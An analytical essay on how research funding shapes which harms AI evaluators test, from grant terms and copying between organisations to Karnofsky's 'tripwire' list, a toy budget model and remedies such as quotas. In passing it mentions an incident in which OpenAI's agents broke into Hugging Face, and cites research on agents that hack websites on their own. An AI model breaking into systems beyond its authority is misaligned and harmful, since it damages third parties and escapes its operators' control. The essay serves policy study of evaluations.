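The AI Safety Fund's grants are at most $600,000, which is no more than 15% of what Myers thought a 30% change of direction would cost. If AI evaluators were like established biomedical scientists, grants of this size would hardly change what they study.

I expect funding to change what engineers study fairly easily, but to have little effect on what subject experts study. An engineer who builds automated tasks for AI agents can write tasks about hacking this year and financial fraud next year, using the same computers and consulting a different specialist, while a virologist can't make that switch. Funding therefore probably has the most influence on the choice of topics at general-purpose evaluation companies.

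New organisations have no earlier topic to leave, so the difficulty of switching may not apply to them. The closest comparison is with students choosing a doctoral topic. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) looked at years when Congress gave the US Department of Energy unexpectedly more or less for a technology than the department had requested. In the preliminary results, 10% more funding led to about 2% to 4% more dissertations on that technology, at $3 million to $6 million for each extra one. Funding therefore seems to draw new researchers to a topic, though slowly and expensively.

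Beginners also need the backing of someone already in the field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes fare worse if they try to change discipline, even before they have built up any expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. If AI evaluation works similarly, a newcomer known to established researchers will win a grant more easily than a hospital researcher unknown in the field.

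Steering is also harder to judge when a grant creates a new organisation. A start-up that exists only because of a grant for cyber evaluations had no other topic to give up, so the comparison has to be with what its founders would have done without the grant. The grant steered them if they would have tested chatbots for bias, but if they would have taken jobs at a security company, it added an evaluator without taking one away from work on another harm.

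Myers found that the shift in research fades, but that is less reassuring in a field as young as AI evaluation. Four to five years is a small part of a biologist's career, but the AI Safety Fund started only in late 2023. A temporary shift could last through the whole period in which evaluators write the first tests and governments get used to running them.

### How a grant can shape a test

Funders can also steer research after a team has chosen its topic and won the money. Anthropic's 2024 call set out in detail what the company considered a good evaluation. A test should be hard enough to be relevant to the capabilities that the company's policy then listed for ASL-3 and ASL-4, the upper AI Safety Levels, "and/or human-expert level behavior". It should run efficiently, preferably without people, and 1,000 or 10,000 tasks are better than 100, other things being equal. Where possible, it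 should follow the format of METR or of Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations.

Grantees would also work directly with Anthropic's specialists, including its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities. The company expected a test to need several rounds of revision. It advised teams to start with one to five questions, run a model on them and read its answers.

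These terms might change how a team studies whether chatbots make lonely people more isolated. The call invited work on dependence, so the team could win a grant without changing its topic. Suppose it first plans to follow 200 users for six months. That study is slow, needs human participants, and doesn't fit software that gives a model a task and scores the answer. So the team instead writes 5,000 messages from imaginary lonely users and has another model grade the chatbot's replies. Anthropic's specialists help remove the messages that are too easy. The finished test is still about dependence, but it measures what the chatbot writes rather than whether its users see their friends less.

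Funding terms can steer researchers' methods as well as their topics, and this can change what we learn just as much. Requirements that look neutral between topics may favour harms that a model can display in a single answer. A biology team, for example, has much less to lose from such requirements than teams studying other harms, because whether a model can troubleshoot a virus culture is close to what the biology team already wanted to know.

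Anthropic's terms did not force this outcome. In its call, the company said that small, high-quality tests were also valuable, asked for formats beyond multiple choice, and proposed trials with thousands of human participants. Advice from its specialists could make a test much better. Anthropic noted that when models did very well on a safety evaluation, experts usually realised that the result was not enough to worry them. An outside team might publish such a test without noticing that high scores on it are not enough to cause worry. The risk is that the specialists also decide what would be worrying, so a test made to satisfy them reflects the threats they already have in mind.

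If every test runs in the same software, Inspect, a government can add a new one in an afternoon and compare its results across models. This makes governments more likely to adopt new tests, but the prospect of adoption already favours hacking and biology, and it can influence what a team studies before the team receives any funding.

Researchers can detect whether funding steered a project's method by comparing its proposal with the test it finally delivers. Funders have both and could publish them together, at least for topics that don't require secrecy.

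### Six grantees before and after

The AI Safety Fund's second round of grants allows a rough check on whether funding changed what researchers study. Similar work by a grantee before the calls for proposals in late 2024 suggests that the fund chose someone already studying the topic, while a subject new to the grantee suggests that the funding redirected their research. The university grants are harder to judge because the Frontier Model Forum's announcement names institutions but not individual researchers.

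| Grantee | Earlier work | Funded project | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Questions about virology | Whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Selection, with a new method |
| FutureHouse | LAB-Bench, on laboratory science | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Selection |
| University of Illinois | Agents that hack websites | Cyber risks of agents that operate computers | Probably selection |
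| Nemesys Insights | Prompts about bacterial threats | "ICS" benchmark and uplift study | Possibly redirection |
| Morgan State University | Depends on the researchers | Cybersecurity work with and without AI | Unclear |
| University of Toronto | Depends on the researchers | Sanctions in groups of agents | Unclear |

FutureHouse is the clearest example of a group that was already doing the kind of work the fund later paid for. It released LAB-Bench in the summer of 2024, before the fund opened its calls, and then won money for another benchmark of AI in science. Daniel Kang's group at Illinois reported early in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 could hack websites without human help. If that group holds the grant, the fund paid it to continue that work.

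SecureBio was already a biosecurity organisation, so its subject did not come from the fund. But its virology test consists of questions, while the new project examines whether agents can carry out tasks, which is closer to what developers and the fund, in its calls, were asking about by then. The fund also supported the virology test, so we can't use that test to tell what SecureBio would have done without the fund.

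Nemesys is the grantee most likely to have changed subject because of funding. Its first grant was for work on bacteria, and if "ICS" means industrial control systems, its second took it into cybersecurity just as the fund was asking for cyber evaluations. But at the end of 2025 it was still waiting for a review of its bacterial prompts, so it may have added a subject rather than left one. Both subjects are on developers' lists of threats, so even if the fund did steer Nemesys, it didn't draw an evaluator away from an unlisted harm.

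The Toronto grant can't support the complaint that new evaluations test only the threats on developers' lists. Even if the researchers had never worked on AI before, the grant funded them to study groups of agents, which are not on those lists. For the Morgan State grant, the answer depends on whether the researchers had already tested AI tools or had studied only human defenders and attackers.

The fund therefore probably chose teams already studying the topic in three of the six cases, and may plausibly have changed what the team studied in one. That fits a fund that considered applicants' track records. There is a reasonable case for choosing teams this way, because *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that research may have less impact when targeted funding draws scientists away from familiar areas. But all six cases are winners, so they leave out any teams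 that changed their plans, applied and lost.

### Why organisations grow alike

Evaluators could come to study similar topics even if no grant ever changed what a researcher studied. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field come to resemble each other, even when this doesn't make them more efficient.

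Organisations may face pressure from others they depend on, or from the law. DiMaggio and Powell called this pressure coercive, though it need not involve threats. Under the European Commission's tender, for example, contractors must set thresholds and build tests. A contractor that would rather interview people harmed by manipulation must find other funding for those interviews.

Organisations also copy others when they are unsure what works, which DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic isomorphism. Nobody has a settled method for testing whether a chatbot gives good emotional support, so EMPATH takes some of its measures from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Borrowing them saved work and probably made the test more credible, and no funder had to ask for it.

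The remaining route is normative, meaning that people who share training, employers and professional circles come to agree on what counts as good work. Anthropic, for example, now gives a team from METR access like that of its own employees. People who work this closely together may start to worry about the same threats without anyone intending it.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to grow more alike when their field has unclear goals and depends on one source of money or several similar ones. AI evaluation fits the condition about goals well but the one about funding only partly, since the British government and the AI Safety Fund paid for such different work. Even where projects are similar, the theory makes it hard to show why, because one grant can work through all three routes at once: the funder sets the terms, the applicant copies a benchmark that won funding last time, and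 the reviewers are former colleagues of both.

The routes lead to different predictions about what happens when funders change their priorities. If evaluators follow contracts, they should change topics soon after the terms change. If they copy earlier work, they would keep studying hacking and biology until someone had visible success studying another harm. If shared training matters most, new money for studying courts or schools would have little effect until the people who hire evaluators and review their proposals had different training.

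## Arguments for and against concentrating on a few threats

Evaluators who all test the same few threats may be copying one another, but they may also be right about which threats matter most. If a model could help a novice start a pandemic, funding ten teams to check for that might be a better use of money than funding each team to check for a different, smaller harm.

### Severe harms and the chance to repair them

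Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues in detail for a short list of six "tripwires", capabilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections ready. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber-attack, and the other two are persuasion and automated AI research. He looked for threats with a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of doing more than $100 billion. A biological weapon could easily qualify, since COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars.

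Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a threat that may fall short. A model that helped criminals cheat people at scale could do a lot of harm, but he thinks the first incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses became enormous. Early incidents can't be relied on to prompt better defenses against an engineered pathogen in time.

But banks fight fraud because it costs them money. A company whose hiring model ranks disabled applicants too low may lose nothing and never notice. The British government dropped bias from its evaluator's remit even though bias had documented victims. So a harm that society could repair may still go unrepaired. Irreversibility is a strong reason to test for pathogens first, but it hardly justifies ignoring harms to people who have little power to demand a repair.

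Karnofsky's list also doesn't rank threats purely by damage. His main example of a cyber-attack is NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, and he concedes that the case for cyber is probably weaker than for some of his other threats, though he wrote this well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He gives no damage figure for persuasion, which he includes because undermining an election seems plausibly bad enough. If persuasion can qualify on that basis, other harms that are hard to measure in dollars deserve the same consideration.

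Karnofsky also chose his criteria to decide which threats need tripwires, a narrower purpose than deciding what to test. A tripwire is part of a promise to delay a model until difficult protections are ready. If a threat has a quick, cheap fix, he argues, developers can apply it without needing a tripwire. Suppose a week of extra training would stop a chatbot from encouraging lonely users to avoid their friends. That threat would not meet his criteria, but someone would still have to check whether the training had worked. Coefficient Giving drew on his list to decide which benchmarks to fund, so a threat that needs a benchmark could go without one because it is quick and cheap to fix.

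### Thresholds, repetition and weak tests

A short list of threats makes it easier to agree in advance on what a bad result means. Karnofsky pairs his tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for biological weapons might test whether amateurs can use a model's advice to complete harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon. Evaluators could then design tests of the necessary steps that are easier to run, because a model that fails one of those steps would probably fail the whole task. As a precedent, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory challenged physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without classified information.

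A threshold makes a difference only if someone acts on it. Some of the 16 experts the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed for *Under the radar?* (2024) said that evaluations did not always change companies' practices or release decisions. Thresholds are also possible for harms other than weapons. For persuasion, Karnofsky suggests comparing the cost of changing one vote with AI to the cost of changing one through television advertising or canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues have since compared AI with professional canvassers, though not by cost. Some harms may lack a threshold because nobody has funded the work of setting one.

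It can be valuable for several teams to test the same threat, even if they find nothing new. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The report argues that independent assessment could have given governments better evidence. An AI developer has a similar interest in how people see its products, so an outsider who repeats its bioweapons tests isn't wasting money.

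Each additional team adds less benefit, though. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability that a model has. If teams work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 9% with two teams, 2.7% with three and about 0.8% with four. For a possible pandemic, even the fourth team's reduction of about two percentage points may be worth funding. But if all four teams use the same questions and software, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance that all four miss the capability stays near 30%. Bommasani and colleagues also value outside evaluators for their varied backgrounds, which help them find blind spots. Teams that repeat one another's methods lose much of that advantage.

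Another argument for concentration is that the tests for the favoured threats are still poor. Coefficient Giving wants tests that can "rule in" a danger, where a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests can only reassure people, and only while models fail them. The funder cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts, which described an "evaluation gap" and called current methods immature.

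That is a good reason to pay for better biology and hacking tests, but not for every new entrant to build one. Coefficient Giving expects the tasks to challenge the world's best specialists and take them days or more, which suits a few well-funded expert teams better than twenty small ones. Tests for social harms are weak too. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research in which language models showed prejudice against speakers of a dialect, a form of covert racism that tests for explicit racism may miss. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses emotional dependence on chatbots, for which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold. So some experts who review the whole field consider more threats than the developers list.

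### Threats that nobody has listed

An academic told the Ada Lovelace Institute that anticipating everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose model was "an intractable problem". Karnofsky defends a short list, but in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) he also warns that many potential risks that have not yet emerged could do so quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face was partly a surprise of this kind. OpenAI's list included cyber-attacks, but the company had no threshold for groups of agents acting together.

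Adding ten familiar harms to a funding call would do little about unknown threats, because nobody can write a test for a threat that nobody has imagined. Broad measures of ability may help more. Karnofsky treats skill at AI research as an early sign of skill at other research, including robotics and surveillance, so one test can give some warning about several threats. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for developers and users to report harm after a model's release, much as doctors report the side effects of drugs. Those reports could reveal a harm that no evaluator had thought to test for. Unknown threats are therefore a better argument for monitoring and exploratory research than for a longer list of benchmarks.

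### Harms that are already happening

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, objected to a narrow idea of AI safety in their 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?* Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes their claim that only a sociotechnical approach can limit AI's "current and potential dangers". Such an approach studies the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. If Lazar and Nelson are right, adding discrimination or job losses to a list of model tests would not be enough, because tests of a model alone can miss the causes of both present and future harms.

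Some people think a broader definition of safety confuses very different problems. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who thinks it absurd to combine threats to human civilisation with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. These positions are partly compatible, because a funder could judge every proposal on its merits and still spend most of its money on pandemics. But it would have to consider how much good a proposal about bias would do before rejecting it.

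Defenders of concentrating on a few threats can also argue that harms already happening leave evidence to study. Courts, journalists and statisticians can examine a hiring model that has already rejected people, but waiting for evidence of an AI-assisted pandemic would be disastrous. On this view, tests before release should concentrate on threats that people can't safely study after release.

This is probably the best argument for a short list, but it holds only if someone can see the present harms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged only 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. Where developers withhold that information, the remedy is to make them disclose it, and more model tests would be a poor substitute.

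### Whose judgement, and what is easy to measure

In late 2024 most proposals for tripwires came from AI companies, which explained little about how they had chosen them. Karnofsky did not criticise the companies for this, because models might have advanced for years while they waited for thorough research. He wanted his own list to start a more public discussion. To compile it, he talked to the companies' safety teams, the British and American safety institutes, and specialists helping to design tests. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

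The list may still be right. Companies know their models better than anyone else, and officials and outside testers had worried about weapons and hacking before the frameworks existed. But someone who consults only people already working on a set of threats is unlikely to hear that the set is incomplete. Karnofsky recognised this problem and called for a formal exercise to list all plausible threats with help from a broad range of experts. He also said the public should help decide which catastrophes justify costly protections.

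The methods can also favour the people who already use them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is heading towards "a proliferation of technocratic practices", and calls for a wider range of people to be involved. Benchmarks can become standard by accident. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, OpenAI used HellaSwag and MMLU to test GPT-3, and other developers then adopted them because they made comparison convenient, not necessarily because they measured anything regulators or the public needed to know.

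Ease of measurement affected Karnofsky's choices too. He wrote that there were many possible dangers from persuasion and manipulation, but he picked political persuasion partly because it was well suited to a concrete test. That is sensible for a first test, since an evaluation is only useful if someone can run it. The danger is that funders may later treat the measurable part of a problem as the whole problem. Two years on, the other parts are still difficult to measure. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports continuing difficulty in measuring social effects and reliance on organisations to assess themselves.

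### An illustration with three threats

The most important threat is not always the one that most needs another evaluator. The following numbers are invented to illustrate why.

In a hypothetical example, three threats have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The value of testing each threat is its weight multiplied by the square root of the money spent on it, so each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. Other funders already spend 90 units on the first threat, 10 on the second and nothing on the third. A new funder has 10 units to spend.

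Suppose the newcomer gives *b* units to the second threat and *c* to the third. Extra money would then add value at a rate of 1/√(10 + *b*) on the second threat and 1/(2√*c*) on the third. At the best split these rates are equal, because otherwise the newcomer could gain by moving money between the two threats, so 10 + *b* = 4*c*. Since *b* + *c* = 10, the newcomer should give 6 units to the second threat and 4 to the third, which makes both rates 0.25. The first threat has the largest weight, but its rate is only 3/(2√90), or about 0.16, so it gets nothing.

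In the second version, testing the third threat yields nothing until someone has spent 8 units on it, and then yields the square root of the amount spent above 8. The 4 units from the earlier plan would yield nothing, and all 10 would yield √2, or 1.41. The newcomer does best by giving all 10 to the second threat, which yields 2√20 − 2√10, or 2.62.

| Newcomer's spending on the three threats | Value added, first version | Value added, second version |
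|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0, 10, 0 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| 0, 6, 4 | 3.68 | 1.68 |

The first version assumes a square root, which favours neglected threats because the first units spent on any threat are the most valuable. Even a trivial threat would therefore deserve a little money if nobody else was testing for it. The second version drops this assumption for the third threat.

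In practice, a team's budget matters relative to what it must spend before it learns anything useful. In comments to NIST, the American standards agency, Apollo Research said that certain resources and other requirements must be in place before any evaluation can happen. These requirements vary with the method as well as the threat. A small team could use simulated users to get a first look at whether a chatbot encourages dependence, as in the first version. But if a regulator would accept only a six-month study of real users, the same harm belongs in the second version, and a small grant would be wasted.

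The newcomer also needs to know whether other funders spend nothing on the third threat. Developers may already test for it privately, in which case the first few units would add less. The weights also matter, and they depend on the arguments about severity above. But even someone who fully accepts the developers' ranking of threats could conclude that the next team should work on something else.

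Start-up costs also make cooperation worthwhile. In the second version, a funder with 30 units would do equally well by giving them all to the second threat or by giving 15.6 to the second and 14.4 to the third. With more than 30, it would do better to test both. Four newcomers with 10 units each would therefore do better by pooling their 40 units and testing the third threat too. If they acted separately, one after another, each would have good reason not to test it.

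### Remedies and their costs

A funder could let applicants propose their own threats, as the British systemic safety grants did. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* told applicants that future risks from AI "remain largely unknown", and that they could apply to work on problems missing from its list. The scheme funded work on a wide range of subjects, but only three of its 20 projects were clearly evaluations. One reason is that the call was strict about methods. On misinformation, for example, the institute would consider work on helping people trust legitimate content, but ruled out work on making models more accurate. Applications to an open call also take more effort to judge, and this call needed more than 150 outside reviewers.

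Coefficient Giving's exception for unlisted capabilities is narrower because applicants must produce the threat model, which is some of the hardest work, before they receive any money. A funder could instead offer small grants for threat models and larger grants for the tests that the best models justify. This would cost far less than building a benchmark for every proposed harm and leave a public record of why the funder rejected some threats.

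Quotas would be stricter, since a funder would have to reserve part of its budget for harms outside developers' frameworks. No funder announced such a quota in the main funding calls for AI evaluations between 2023 and 2026. The closest precedent is the money that the US National Institutes of Health sets aside for particular subjects. Myers found that this money moved the winners' work towards those subjects only temporarily.

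If a quota made the newcomer in the illustration spend 40% of its money on the third threat, it would make the best possible choice in the first version but lose 36% of the value it could have added in the second. A quota also gives applicants a reason to describe their existing work in new terms, so the funder would have to check what they deliver and not just the titles of their projects.

Funders could also share information about what each supports and divide up the gaps. Some of the people interviewed for a 2024 Ada Lovelace Institute report wanted governments to coordinate this planning. They saw promise in the UK AI Safety Institute's early efforts, but several stressed that it had to be protected from political shifts. Seven months after the report came out, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute and told it not to focus on bias. A central coordinator can save money by preventing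 duplication, but if everyone relies on it, a single political decision can leave a harm with no one evaluating it.

The June 2026 multi-agent call from Google DeepMind and its four partners is a looser kind of coordination. It is too early to judge the research. The partners also had to agree on what to leave out, such as inequality in who can deploy powerful agents. Pooling money can pay for an expensive new subject, but it doesn't fill gaps that interest none of the partners.

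The people whom AI affects could also help to set priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators rarely involve them, and independent evaluators said their clients had never asked about it. Stanford Ethics in Society notes that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, though it says their exact role is still an open question. Involving affected people could change what a test measures as well as which threat it covers. For example, someone who had become dependent on a chatbot might tell evaluators to worry less about its tone and more about how often it starts a conversation late at night.

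One interviewee suggested designing evaluation tools with affected groups, and pointed to an algorithmic impact assessment developed for Britain's National Health Service. That approach works best when a system has a known use, because the developer can then find the patients. Another interviewee said it was hard to identify the affected community when testing a general ability such as cooperation. Involving people properly costs money, and one independent evaluator said the field still had to discuss who should pay, and whether this was a public good or something to expect of auditing agencies. Research cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that companies often restrict participation to prevent feedback that threatens their profits. If affected people may comment on a test but have no say in what happens when a model fails it, they can give their time and still be ignored.
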